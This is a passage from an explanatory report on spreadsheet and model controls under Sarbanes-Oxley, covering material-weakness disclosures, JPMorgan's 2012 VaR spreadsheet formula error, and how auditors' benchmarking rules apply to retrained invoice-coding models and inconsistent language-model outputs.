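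As with Fannie Mae and Kodak, some of these errors were in the formulas and others in the data. Someone reading Foamex's formulas might have found the error, but finding Rentrak's required comparing its data with the source. Most of the disclosures are too vague to be sorted this way. RTI International Metals, a titanium producer, listed completeness, accuracy, validity, restricted access and review as areas of concern. It said that its controls were either badly designed or had not worked as designed, but not whether anyone had ever checked a formula.

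The best early count comes from the research firm Audit Analytics, whose data Leon and colleagues used. Between 2004 and the first half of 2008, 113 annual reports from 77 companies disclosed material weaknesses caused by inadequate spreadsheet controls. There were more reports than companies, so some companies apparently took more than a year to fix the problem. One of the 77, the furniture retailer Design Within Reach, had no effective controls in 2006 to restrict access to its spreadsheets or prevent unauthorised changes to formulas. Fannie Mae had essentially the same problem three years earlier.

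The count averages about 25 reports a year, which is small compared with the total. By 2005, according to Panko, the research firm Glass, Lewis & Company had analysed 899 cases of reported material weaknesses of any kind. The PCAOB calculated that 12% of the audits in 2004 and early 2005 found controls ineffective. Yet most companies used important spreadsheets in their financial reporting.

Either good controls or a lack of testing could explain why so few companies reported spreadsheet weaknesses. Companies disclose only the weaknesses that someone has found and judged serious, so firms that do not test their spreadsheets have the least to disclose. Panko describes a vicious cycle in which these firms never learn how many errors their spreadsheets contain, and therefore see no reason to test. He also writes that auditors in the first round tended to concentrate on strikingly bad parts of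 a company's reporting, which would have left many ordinary spreadsheets unexamined.

Companies also had reasons to keep quiet. Share prices fell by an average of 4% right after the announcements that Glass, Lewis studied. Another firm found that more than 60% of companies reporting a material weakness in 2004 replaced their chief financial officer within three months. Some of those officers might have left over the underlying problems even without a disclosure, but the figure would still worry a colleague deciding how to describe a faulty workbook. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, predicted that in the assessments for 2005 most companies and auditors would issue vague statements about spreadsheet controls or ignore spreadsheets entirely. RTI's wording that May is an example of what they meant.

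### Company practice before and after the Act

Surveys from before the Act found that few organisations had formal policies on building spreadsheets. About half had informal guidelines, according to Leon and colleagues, and organisations seldom enforced either. Surveys published in 2007 and 2009 found that most organisations still had no formal policy for ensuring spreadsheet quality. In a survey of 45 businesses, most did not use input controls, auditing tools, change tracking or cell protection once a spreadsheet was in use.

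Those surveys covered spreadsheets used for every purpose. Leon and colleagues think financial reporting is the exception, because public companies had to put controls in place there, and that how well those controls work is still an open question. This is plausible, but a legal duty is weak evidence of what staff did each quarter.

Panko's poll is more direct. In May 2005, only months after most large companies had finished their first assessments, 56% of respondents said that their firms tested a quarter or less of the spreadsheets that were material to financial reporting. Panko suspects that many of the other respondents counted just looking a spreadsheet over as testing. The respondents had joined a webcast by the accounting firm Deloitte, so they may not be typical. Without an earlier poll asking the same question, the figures cannot show whether testing had become more common.

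People who worked with finance departments told Compliance Week that many companies had made inventories of their spreadsheets in the first year, but that accounting staff often saved their own copies outside the protected folders, which defeated version control. Joseph Prudente, director of internal audit at the accounting firm Rothstein Kass, said that 90% of spreadsheet developers put their own work into use because they did not think of a spreadsheet as software. His figure is an impression, and his firm advised companies on controls, but the figure fits the poll. Companies seem to have adopted inventories faster than independent testing, probably because making a list takes less skill and time.

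Section 404 may also have discouraged staff from building new spreadsheets. Michael Heintz of PA Consulting Group said that some controllers would never have asked for certain workbooks if they had known how painful it would be to monitor them. Counts of material weaknesses do not capture any such benefit or the errors that locked cells and second readers prevented.

Researchers would need to compare companies that had to comply with similar companies that did not to measure such benefits. Large US companies all came under section 404 at about the same time, and smaller companies, which started later, differed in too many other ways to serve as a comparison. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the greatest risks. Any fall in reported spreadsheet weaknesses after that could have come from better spreadsheets or from fewer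 tests.

### Spreadsheets in recent analyses

Spreadsheets have almost disappeared from recent analyses of material weaknesses. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports for fiscal year 2025 and does not list spreadsheets among its themes. In those reports, 238 companies, or 7%, disclosed at least one material weakness, compared with 9% the year before and 4% in 2021. Nearly all the weaknesses involved poor documentation, policies or procedures. A lack of accounting staff or expertise contributed at 73% of the 238 companies. Problems with information technology, including security and access, contributed at 58%, up from 31% in 2021.

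*Your 2026 Audit Committee Agenda* (Ervine, 2026) reports a similar result from a longer analysis, in which the software company Ideagen studied 20 years of section 404 disclosures. The leading issues were accounting personnel, segregation of duties, information technology, disclosure controls and non-routine transactions.

These analyses do not show that companies have solved the spreadsheet problem, because the categories describe causes and a bad spreadsheet can fall under several of them. A workbook that anyone in the department can open and alter is an access weakness, and if nobody has written down how it works, it is also a documentation weakness. KPMG also found that companies reported imprecise reviews and failed to document that the information they produced for use in controls was complete and accurate. Finance staff prepare much of that information in spreadsheets. Some companies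 have moved calculations into formal systems since 2005, but these analyses cannot show how many.

The rise in IT weaknesses is just as hard to interpret. KPMG attributes it partly to companies including more systems in their assessments. Companies that examine more systems will find more weaknesses, even if no system has become less reliable. Many weaknesses persist after they are found. Of the 740 companies that disclosed one between 2021 and 2025, 269 did so in more than one year.

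Several of PwC's spreadsheet controls need a second person, so they depend on staffing. The consulting firm Protiviti, which Ervine quotes, warns that AI-related layoffs can weaken segregation of duties if companies do not consider controls when planning the cuts. If a finance team loses the person who tests formula changes, it loses that control even if the workbook stays the same.

In one disclosure that KPMG reproduces, a company reported ineffective automated controls in "certain tools or applications" that it used to convert and load data from outside processors. The manual checks that relied on the resulting information were also ineffective. The tools could have been spreadsheets, scripts or AI models. Unless companies describe such failures more precisely, a count of weaknesses caused by AI models will miss some of them.

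## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model run in spreadsheets

JPMorgan Chase, then the largest US bank holding company, lost more than $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his trades were large enough to move the market.

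Two controls over this portfolio failed in the same quarter. The bank measured the portfolio's risk with a new statistical model, which ran in spreadsheets and contained a wrong formula. Separately, the small group that checked the traders' prices missed some that were too high. Both failures involved spreadsheets, but only the price-checking failure changed the bank's reported profit.

Most of the public evidence about the model comes from a January 2013 report by a management task force at the bank. A board committee agreed with its substance. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the report, warns that regulators and others may take a different view of the facts. A bank investigating itself may prefer to blame clumsy spreadsheets rather than bad intentions, though the task force also criticized the bank's reviewers.

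### Why the CIO wanted a new model

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, leaving out the worst few outcomes. For example, a one-day VaR of $67 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $67 million on about one trading day in 20. Banks use VaR to limit trading, and regulators use it in calculating how much capital a bank needs. A model that gives a lower VaR therefore lets traders hold larger positions under the same limit.

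CIO staff thought their existing model overstated the risk, and the bank also had to prepare for stricter international capital rules. A mathematician in London built the new model. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before, did not get the support he asked for, and reported to the trader who had told him to build it.

In January 2012 the CIO's growing positions pushed the bank over its VaR limit. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, the bank raised the limit temporarily, partly because managers expected the new model to lower the figure. Reviewers had not yet finished evaluating the model.

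### What the reviewers saw

The model needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders. US bank regulators already expected this kind of review, having published guidance on validating models the year before.

The group noticed the main practical weakness, which was that staff had to copy data from one workbook and paste it into another by hand. It called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) also quotes the task force's criticism that staff did this "without sufficient quality control". If someone pastes Tuesday's prices one row too low, the workbook compares the wrong days but still produces a believable number.

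The group approved the model at the end of January anyway and told the CIO to automate it, but the CIO never did. According to an account in the New Statesman, the reviewers discovered this only after the losses, when they also found several other errors.

The reviewers had also tried outcome testing, comparing the model's estimates with the portfolio's daily profits and losses. The task force found that this test covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because the CIO lacked the data for a longer one. Even a short test can reveal a large error. Over 40 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about two days. If the VaR is half what it should be, and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about eight. But a test in January could reveal the formula error only if the workbook already contained it, and the task force could not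 establish when the error was introduced.

### A sum in place of an average

The model used past changes in market estimates of default rates and of how much companies' defaults tend to coincide. The mathematician intended to express each change as a percentage by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their average, but the task force found that the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

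Suppose a default rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Measured against the average of the two rates, the change is 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%. The spreadsheet would divide by their sum instead and show 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%. The result is always half of what it should be, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. If the portfolio loses $10 million for every 1% relative rise in the default rate, the error reduces the estimated loss from about $95 million to about $48 million.

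This kind of error is hard to notice in the output. Because it halves every change, no single day stands out, and a chart of the results has the correct shape. Checking one row with a calculator would have exposed the error.

In April 2012 the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model, which gave $129 million for the same quarter. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives both figures. The formula mistake may not explain all of the difference, because the CIO had wanted a model that gave lower figures, and the task force could not say how much of the fall came from the mistake.

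This also limits the before-and-after test that works well for an ordinary formula change. A reviewer who ran the same data through both models would have seen the large fall everyone expected. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to work out how much the new method should lower the figure and then explain the rest of the fall.

*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) drew attention to the spreadsheet's part in the affair, which the task force described in an appendix. The New Statesman repeated Kwak's account and asked whether Excel was the most dangerous software in the world. That suggestion seems too harsh, since a programmer can divide by the wrong number in any language. A formal IT system would have eliminated the manual copying and kept a record of changes, but someone would still have had to check the formula.

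The traders lost money because the market moved against their very large positions, so the formula did not cause the loss by itself. A correct VaR might have forced them to stop earlier, but $129 million was not a forecast of the $6.2 billion loss, which built up over months rather than in a day. GlobalCapital argued that VaR itself needed reform or replacement because even the best models can fail.

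### The disclosure of the risk figure

VaR appears in a bank's discussion of market risk, outside the financial statements, so the controls over the $67 million figure were disclosure controls. The formula error could mislead investors about the bank's risk without changing its reported income.

The April announcement also did not mention that the bank had changed models. Readers comparing the first-quarter figure with the previous quarter's could not tell how much of any difference came from the portfolio and how much from the new model. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* treats this as a question of whether investors received adequate disclosure under securities law.

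By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth VaR model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, a news report republished by Better Markets. This time the bank disclosed the change and said its effect on average VaR was insignificant. A company that regularly retrains a model used to produce a published figure would have to decide how often it should tell readers about the changes.

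### The valuation failure

The other failure concerned ICFR, because the value of the positions affects income. These derivatives often had no single market price, so the traders had to choose a price within the range of dealers' quotes. A valuation control group inside the CIO then had to check the traders' prices against outside evidence.

The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) describes that group as "woefully ineffective" and not independent enough of the traders. The bank admitted that the CIO's accounting controls were badly deficient and that spreadsheet miscalculations had caused large valuation errors. These pricing mistakes were separate from the faulty VaR formula, and the press release does not mention VaR.

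Several warnings came from outside the control group. Firms on the other side of the trades valued some positions at $500 million less than the traders did and demanded large amounts of collateral. The bank's own investment banking unit used much more conservative prices for the same kinds of derivatives. By late April 2012, senior managers knew that using those prices would have added about $750 million to the CIO's first-quarter losses.

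The audit committee needed to hear about this difference before the bank filed its quarterly report. The difference did not prove that the higher prices were wrong, since two honest valuers can choose different points in a range. The bank admitted that senior managers had not adequately informed the committee, although those managers had themselves rewritten the CIO's valuation policies before the filing. Some executives had also expressed reservations about signing the internal statements that support the officers' certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley.

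In July 2012 JPMorgan announced that it would reissue its first-quarter reports and disclosed that its controls over financial reporting had been insufficient (Carroll, *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co*). The restatement reduced net income for the quarter by $459 million, from about $5.4 billion to $4.9 billion. The bank had repaired the controls by December, so its annual section 404 assessment for 2012 still found these controls effective. Counts of weaknesses at year-end miss failures that are repaired within the year.

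The SEC issued its order on 19 September 2013. The bank paid the SEC $200 million, part of about $920 million in penalties to four regulators in the United States and Britain. NYU Law's database of SEC cases lists provisions on accurate reports, books and records, and on internal accounting controls. It also lists Rule 13a-15, which requires companies to maintain both ICFR and disclosure controls. The weak price checks were a failure of ICFR. The audit committee was not told what managers knew, which was a failure of disclosure controls even though the information concerned a figure in the financial statements.

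The SEC also accused two former traders of fraudulently overvaluing the positions to hide losses, but it dropped the case in 2017. The bank's controls failed whether or not the traders meant to deceive anyone, because the control group's job was to catch wrong prices, deliberate or accidental.

### Which controls were missing and which failed

JPMorgan had more controls over its model than most finance departments have over a spreadsheet. An independent group reviewed the model, documented its main weakness and told the responsible team to fix it. These steps resemble PwC's gap assessment and remediation, but the bank let its Chief Investment Office use the model before the weakness was fixed, and the approval did not lapse when the office failed to automate it.

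Other controls were largely missing. For input control, nobody adequately checked the pasted data against its source. The task force found that staff frequently changed formulas and code without enough change control. It also found that the software behind the model had been defaulting to a different pricing method from the one the Model Review Group had approved, which shows the need to confirm that the approved version is the one in use. The difference had little effect on the VaR, but it led a reviewer to look more closely and find other problems.

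The formula error is harder to classify because nobody knows when it entered the workbook. Either it was there in January and the review missed it, or someone introduced it later and the failure was in change control. A dated copy of the approved workbook would have shown which happened.

Incentives weakened the existing controls. The CIO was over its limit, wanted a lower figure, and pressed the Model Review Group for a decision. The task force found some evidence that the group hurried its review as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the practical flaws. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous case study, argues that the reviewers focused on whether the method was defensible and gave too little weight to who would benefit from it. It also notes that people disputed whether the formula was an honest mistake. The task force called it an operational error.

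An honest mistake is enough to explain what happened. The spreadsheet halved the VaR, so the people who used it most had no reason to complain. If it had doubled the VaR, the traders would have been far over their limit and would have had a strong reason to look for the error. When users are under pressure to stay within a limit, errors in their favor tend to go uncorrected.

The traders knew the portfolio and may have been right that the old model was too cautious, so it made sense to give them some role in the process. The bank could have let them propose a new model and removed most of the reason to hurry by still using the old one for the limit until the two had run side by side for several months.

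The board focused its remedies mainly on oversight. It asked for more systematic reports on model risk, model approvals and breaches of limits, and for people with risk expertise in internal audit. It also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million. Directors might have learned from better reports that the automation was unfinished, but such reports would not have helped anyone find a wrong divisor.

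### The same error in a learned model

Suppose a bank replaces the spreadsheet with a machine-learning model that predicts changes in default rates. A data scientist prepares the training examples with the same faulty formula, so every past change is recorded at half its true size. The model learns to predict changes half as large as they should be. None of its fitted numbers is an error like the spreadsheet's wrong divisor, because together they accurately reproduce the training examples.

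The usual test of such a model would not reveal the error. Data scientists set aside some examples before training and check how well the model predicts them. But these examples contain the same error, so the model would appear accurate. To find the error, someone would have to compare the model's predictions with changes calculated separately from market prices, or read the code that prepared the data. This code is ordinary software, so a second person can inspect it as they would a spreadsheet formula.

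The mistake has a different effect if it is in the model's inputs and the outcomes it is trained to predict are correct. If recent rate changes are half their true size both in training and in later use, the model can learn to give them twice the weight, and its predictions may still be good. Correcting the formula in a spreadsheet would have fixed the error. But if an employee corrects it in the model's live data without retraining the model, the inputs will be twice as large as those it learned from, and it may greatly overstate the risk.

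A model can also give figures that are far too low without any arithmetic mistake. If the bank trains it on a few calm years, it may predict small changes when the market becomes turbulent. It may be accurate for large companies but badly wrong for small ones, or accurate until several prices fall together. Outcome testing can show that losses exceed the estimate too often, but a reviewer may not be able to trace the excess to a particular cause.

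Such a test also needs outcomes that the model's users do not control. In the first quarter of 2012, the CIO's daily profits and losses depended partly on prices its own traders chose. Prices that were too high would have made losses look smaller, so the VaR model could have appeared more accurate than it was. Testing even a sophisticated learned model against those results would have the same problem.

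The learned model would also take more work to repair. JPMorgan's staff could have replaced the sum with an average in the spreadsheet, knowing that every measured change would double. They could not be sure how retraining would change a learned model's results, so the bank would have to test the model again across the whole portfolio before using it.

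## The audit rule for unchanged automated controls, applied to retrained models

Auditors of conventional accounting software can often rely on an earlier test if the program has not changed. A company that retrains its model every month cannot show that the model has stayed the same, so its auditor needs new evidence, usually from a sample of the model's answers. Banks likewise have to test a risk model again after retraining it.

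### Why one test can be enough

Suppose a payment program blocks every invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 5%. An auditor enters an invoice 6% above its order, and the program blocks it. Unless the program changes, it will block similar invoices later, so the auditor needs only one test for each path through the program: an invoice over the limit, one under it, and perhaps one with no order.

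The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which replaced the 2004 audit standard in 2007, lets auditors carry such a test forward from year to year, a practice called benchmarking. They test the control once to set a baseline. In a later year, they retest the general IT controls (those over who can access and change programs, and how the programs run) and verify that the control itself has not changed since the baseline. They may then conclude, without repeating the original test, that the control still works.

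The evidence auditors need depends partly on the strength of the company's change control. One useful record is a report of when programmers compiled the programs now in use, or converted the written code into a form the computer can run. If the payment program's date is still 12 February 2025, nobody has replaced it since then. Benchmarking works best for a control that auditors can match to a particular program and that rarely changes. The PCAOB considers it especially effective for purchased software when a change is unlikely, for instance because the vendor does not let customers alter the code.

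A program can also start giving wrong results without changing. One that calculates interest correctly will produce wrong amounts if someone enters a wrong rate in the table it uses. In another example, from the PCAOB, a control designed for a file with only positive amounts stops working when staff begin to post credits, which are negative. For such reasons auditors must set a new baseline from time to time. The standard sets no interval, but the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) wrote that three years is the usual choice and that companies should not benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue.

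### Software robots

Software robots, which are programs that carry out repetitive office tasks by fixed rules, suit benchmarking well. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, set out 14 requirements for them on behalf of COSO. Many of these, such as an inventory with version numbers and a process for requesting, testing and approving changes, resemble PwC's controls for spreadsheets. The requirements also include regularly comparing the inventory with the robots actually running and preventing the people who develop and test a change from putting it into use.

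For example, a company might use a robot to copy invoices from a website every night and look up the account for each one in a table, which always assigns invoices from supplier 4471 to maintenance. In the first year, an auditor tests the robot and checks the table. The following year, the inventory still lists version 2.3, the log shows no change, and the program file and table match the baseline copies. If the general IT controls also work, the first year's test is still good evidence.

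Eulerich and colleagues ask for more than this. They want companies to run regular functional tests on all relevant robots, keep backups and practise restoring them, and record what each robot does in enough detail for an auditor to reproduce it. They worry most about staff outside the IT department creating robots without telling anyone, which happens because robots are easy to build. Companies in the research behind the guidance, including some in the Fortune 500, reported that robots had multiplied without control and that staff no longer knew how the underlying process worked. An unlisted robot is as hard to control as an unlisted spreadsheet, but once the company finds it, someone can read its rules and test it.

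### Four events in the life of an invoice-coding model

Suppose the company replaces the robot's table with a model that reads each invoice and chooses an account. The choice affects profit because the company deducts maintenance costs in full this year but spreads equipment costs over several years. The model codes 5,000 invoices a month. In March the auditor tested it and found no errors.

In April a data scientist retrains the model on the latest invoices, as the company's schedule requires. The retraining goes through change control only if the company treats every retraining as a change. The program code and its compilation date stay the same, and only a file of fitted numbers is different. If the retraining runs automatically, managers may have approved the schedule once and never looked at the individual results. The March test no longer counts, because any invoice could now go to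 a different account. The PCAOB's warning about tables and parameters concerns data that a conventional program looks up, whereas the fitted numbers in a learned model are nearly the whole control.

The vendor of a hosted model might make the change instead. The company's change control has no record of an update unless the vendor announces it or labels each version. After an unrecorded update, the March test has expired, but perhaps nobody at the company knows. The auditor can apply the PCAOB's rules on service organisations, which are outside firms whose services form part of a client's information system. These rules allow the auditor to use a report by the vendor's own auditor on the vendor's controls, or to test the company's checks on the results it gets back. The company's checks are better evidence that the updated model still codes its invoices correctly, because the vendor's report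 would not show this even if it showed that engineers had tested and approved every update.

The company can also change a language model's behaviour by editing the prompt, the written instruction sent to the model with each invoice. For example, an accountant adds a sentence telling the model to treat annual software licences as prepaid expenses, and the model begins to treat annual maintenance contracts the same way. Change control detects the edit if the prompt is in a protected file with a log, but not if it is in a text box that anyone in the department can rewrite, just as it would not detect a new formula in an unprotected workbook. The March test does not cover the new wording, and the next test needs to include invoices the accountant did not mean to affect.

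Benchmarking is most misleading when nobody changes the model. In June the company buys a German subsidiary, which sends 800 invoices a month in German. Change control records nothing because the code, fitted numbers and prompt are the same. The March test is still evidence about the old kinds of invoice, but not about the German ones. A programmer can list a conventional program's assumptions, such as "all amounts are positive", and staff can check new data against them, but nobody can write a complete list for a learned model. So the company has to watch for new suppliers, languages and types of purchase, and test the model on them as they appear.

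### How many invoices to check

Without benchmarking, the auditor has to sample the model's answers much as if a clerk had produced them. If the model miscodes a share *p* of all invoices, the chance that *n* randomly chosen invoices contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When the sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would be free of errors.

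| Invoices checked, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Checks per year after monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 12 |
| 25 | 11% | 300 |
| 59 | 5% | 708 |
| 299 | 1% | 3,588 |

One correct invoice, treated as a sample, provides almost no evidence. An auditor can rely on a single test of the payment program only because the auditor already knows that the program applies the same rule every time.

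At ten minutes per invoice, 708 checks take 118 hours. A large company can manage this for one model, but it may have dozens. These sample sizes are also sufficient only if the auditor finds no errors. One error among 59 invoices raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 7.8%, and the auditor would need 93 invoices with only one error to return it to 5%. An error does not necessarily mean the control has failed, since the PCAOB does not expect every control to work without exception. The tolerable rate depends on how much money is at stake and what other checks would catch the mistakes.

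To save work, the auditor could draw 59 invoices at random from the whole year. A sample with no errors would still put the year's overall error rate below 5%, but the auditor could miss one bad month. If December's version of the model miscoded 30% of its invoices and the other versions made no errors, the overall rate would be 2.5%. The sample would then contain no errors about 22% of the time.

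The formula also treats each invoice as independent, but a model's errors tend to cluster: if it misreads one invoice from a supplier, it will probably misread the others. Suppose the auditor takes all 59 invoices from just 12 suppliers, and the model codes each supplier's invoices either all correctly or all wrongly. The sample then provides only as much information as 12 independent checks, and the bound on the error rate rises from 5% to about 22%. Drawing at random from the full list avoids this problem, though one supplier's invoices can still all be wrong when the overall error rate is low.

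Unequal amounts are a bigger difficulty, because the bound is on the share of invoices miscoded, while errors in the financial statements are measured in dollars. Suppose the month's 5,000 invoices total $20 million, and 100 large ones make up $12 million of that. If the model miscodes those 100 and no others, its error rate is 2%, and a sample of 59 invoices would include none of them about 30% of the time. The auditor can check all the large invoices, or select invoices with probability proportional to their amounts.

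### Whether language models repeat their answers

When auditors sample invoices, they should check the accounts the company recorded, because a language model may give different answers if they send it the same invoices again, even though nobody has changed anything. How often this happens depends heavily on the task.

Language models answer most consistently when they choose from a fixed list of short answers. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran five kinds of finance and accounting tasks 50 times over 50 days on three OpenAI models that are now old, collecting more than 3.4 million outputs. When asked whether a sentence in a company's report was about the future, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in all 50 runs for more than 92% of sentences. Agreement was somewhat lower when the models sorted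 central bank statements into several categories, a task closer to invoice coding. The less advanced models' earnings forecasts varied substantially.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Wang and Wang compared the models with financial experts who had labelled the tone of news sentences. On over half of the sentences, the models' labels varied less across runs than the experts' labels varied from one expert to another. The experts' labels varied less on fewer than 9%. A company that replaces several clerks with one model may therefore get more uniform coding, but it can no longer ask a clerk for a reason.

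Longer texts are harder to reproduce. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing database queries and summarising information for clients. They ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature zero, the lowest setting, two small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (fitted numbers) gave identical output every time. GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters, scored 12.5% for consistency on each task. On the questions about annual reports, Llama-3.3-70B scored 75% and Mistral-Medium 56%.

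Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that companies should use small models for regulated work, and they class the largest as "non-compliant". Their evidence is too weak to support these conclusions. They tested only one model of that size, and they counted any difference in the text as a failure, even a harmless change of wording. Section 404 does not require identical wording. Even for 16 identical outputs out of 16, their 95% interval includes a true rate of identical outputs of about 81%.

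The equipment that runs a model can also cause variation. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which slightly altered the arithmetic. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's servers are.

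Newer models still give inconsistent answers to close questions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged three times, for each set of simulated data, whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time for a model called Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model than GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer all three times on only 45% of the sets with no real pattern and 15% of those with a weak one. This is evidence against the idea that small models are naturally consistent. A weak statistical pattern is harder to judge than a typical invoice, so inconsistent answers are probably less common in invoice coding.

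Total scores can make models look more repeatable than they are. In *QuantEval* (2026), the total scores of three commercial models on finance questions typically varied by less than half a percentage point between runs. But a model can get the same total each time while answering different questions correctly, and an auditor needs to know whether it would treat the same invoice the same way each time.

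*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) has better evidence of stability, with three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. Differences between the responses accounted for about 96% of the variance. Since the square root of the remaining 4% is 0.2, the standard deviation between repeats was about a fifth of the overall standard deviation. This variation hardly matters for research on averages, but it could be material for a single large accrual.

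An agent is a program in which a language model looks things up and takes several steps by itself. It can also reach the same answer through different steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented cases in two financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled errors in financial data, it made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. In one case, which involved a trade with a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs but referred it to a person in only one. A company that relied on this referral as a control would not have had it in the other two.

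These percentages depend on the number of repetitions. Khatchadourian calculates that a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give three identical answers 73% of the time, but eight identical answers only 43% of the time. He ran the local models eight times and the hosted ones three times, so the hosted models had fewer chances to give a different answer.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may make the same decision every time because it overlooks the same fact every time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier version of Khatchadourian's work in which small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. If a model were perfectly repeatable, the result of testing it on one invoice would stay valid for that invoice indefinitely, but the auditor would still need a sample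 or a readable rule to know how it would handle the next one.

### Ways to keep an earlier test useful

A company that uses a hosted model can ask for a fixed, dated version, so that updates happen only when it chooses. The vendor may still alter the servers and will probably retire the version eventually, and a fixed version does not solve the problem of the German invoices. Khatchadourian warns that fixing the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, does not guarantee the same result. *FinBalance* (2026), a test of models on accounting reconciliations, notes that closed hosted models do not let users set a seed for this purpose.

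Another option is to stop retraining before the end of the period. The auditor's opinion on ICFR concerns the last day of the fiscal year, and the evidence has to cover a sufficient period, which can be shorter than the year. If the company freezes its model from October to December, one sample can cover the version in use at year-end, and the auditor doesn't need to test earlier versions for this opinion. But if the auditor also wants to rely on the model's coding to reduce other work in the financial statement audit, the evidence must cover the whole period of that reliance, which may include nine earlier versions. Freezing also allows drift to build up just before year-end, when the figures matter most. For example, a model frozen in October won't be updated for a change in suppliers' invoices in November.

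When the company retrains the model, it can run the old and new versions on the same invoices. Suppose both versions code March's 5,000 invoices and disagree on 40. An accountant reviews those 40 and finds that the new version is right on 25, the old one on 10 and neither on 5. The new version makes 15 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the March sample put the old error rate below 5%, the new rate on these invoices is below 4.7%. The accountant checks 40 invoices instead of a new sample of 59, and sees every invoice whose coding changed.

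The comparison works only if the data scientist keeps the March invoices out of the new training data. Otherwise the new version may reproduce answers it was trained on. The comparison also misses errors that both versions make. With a language model, some of the 40 differences may be ordinary variation between runs, so the company should run the old version twice to see how often its answers change. Khatchadourian recommends changing one component at a time and keeping a full record of each run, including the settings sent to the vendor. In his own data, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for one vendor's models when the requests had not included a temperature.

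Running each invoice through the model several times and taking the most common answer makes the results more consistent. In Wang and Wang's experiment, most of the improvement came within three to five runs. However, a model that consistently mistakes equipment for maintenance will usually repeat the mistake in all five runs. When runs disagree, having a person check the invoice is probably more useful than taking the most common answer.

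If a new version turns out to be faulty, the company can restore the old one, provided it kept the fitted numbers, the prompt and the settings together. COSO's advice to practise restoring robots also applies to models. Restoring the model does not correct entries already in the ledger. A faulty version that ran for ten days would have coded about 1,700 invoices, and staff would have to find the wrong ones. A company that uses a hosted model may be unable to restore the old version if the vendor has withdrawn it.

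For many invoices, the company can avoid the problem by using the model only to draft rules. The model proposes a table that matches suppliers to accounts, an accountant reviews and approves it, and an ordinary software robot applies it. The auditor can then benchmark the robot. The table doesn't work for a contractor who sells both repairs and new equipment, because the two belong in different accounts. A model would have been most useful for invoices like these.

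### The PCAOB's position in 2026

The PCAOB has not changed the benchmarking rule to deal with AI. The amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 change one paragraph on planning and supervision and add another at the end of the main text. Separate amendments from 2024 cover auditors' use of technology to analyse data and apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. These amendments emphasise IT controls and, according to an SEC notice, mainly changed the standards on audit evidence and on responses to risk.

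The existing wording settles the case of scheduled retraining, because a control with new fitted numbers has changed since its baseline. It is less clear about a hosted model that keeps its name and version while the vendor alters the servers. It also gives auditors no method for benchmarking a control that can give different answers to the same input, because it is based on the premise that a fully automated control will generally keep working unless someone changes it.

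On 5 May 2026 the PCAOB updated its list of projects, which, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026), included research on whether the board needs to act because of "technology-based tools" used by "auditors and preparers". Preparers are the companies that produce financial statements, so the research could cover a model that codes invoices as well as software that auditors use. In June the PCAOB (2026) asked for public comments on its standard-setting and research agendas. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended continuing the research on data and technology. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reported on 1 October that the board had revised its agendas. As of early December the board had not proposed a new benchmarking rule.

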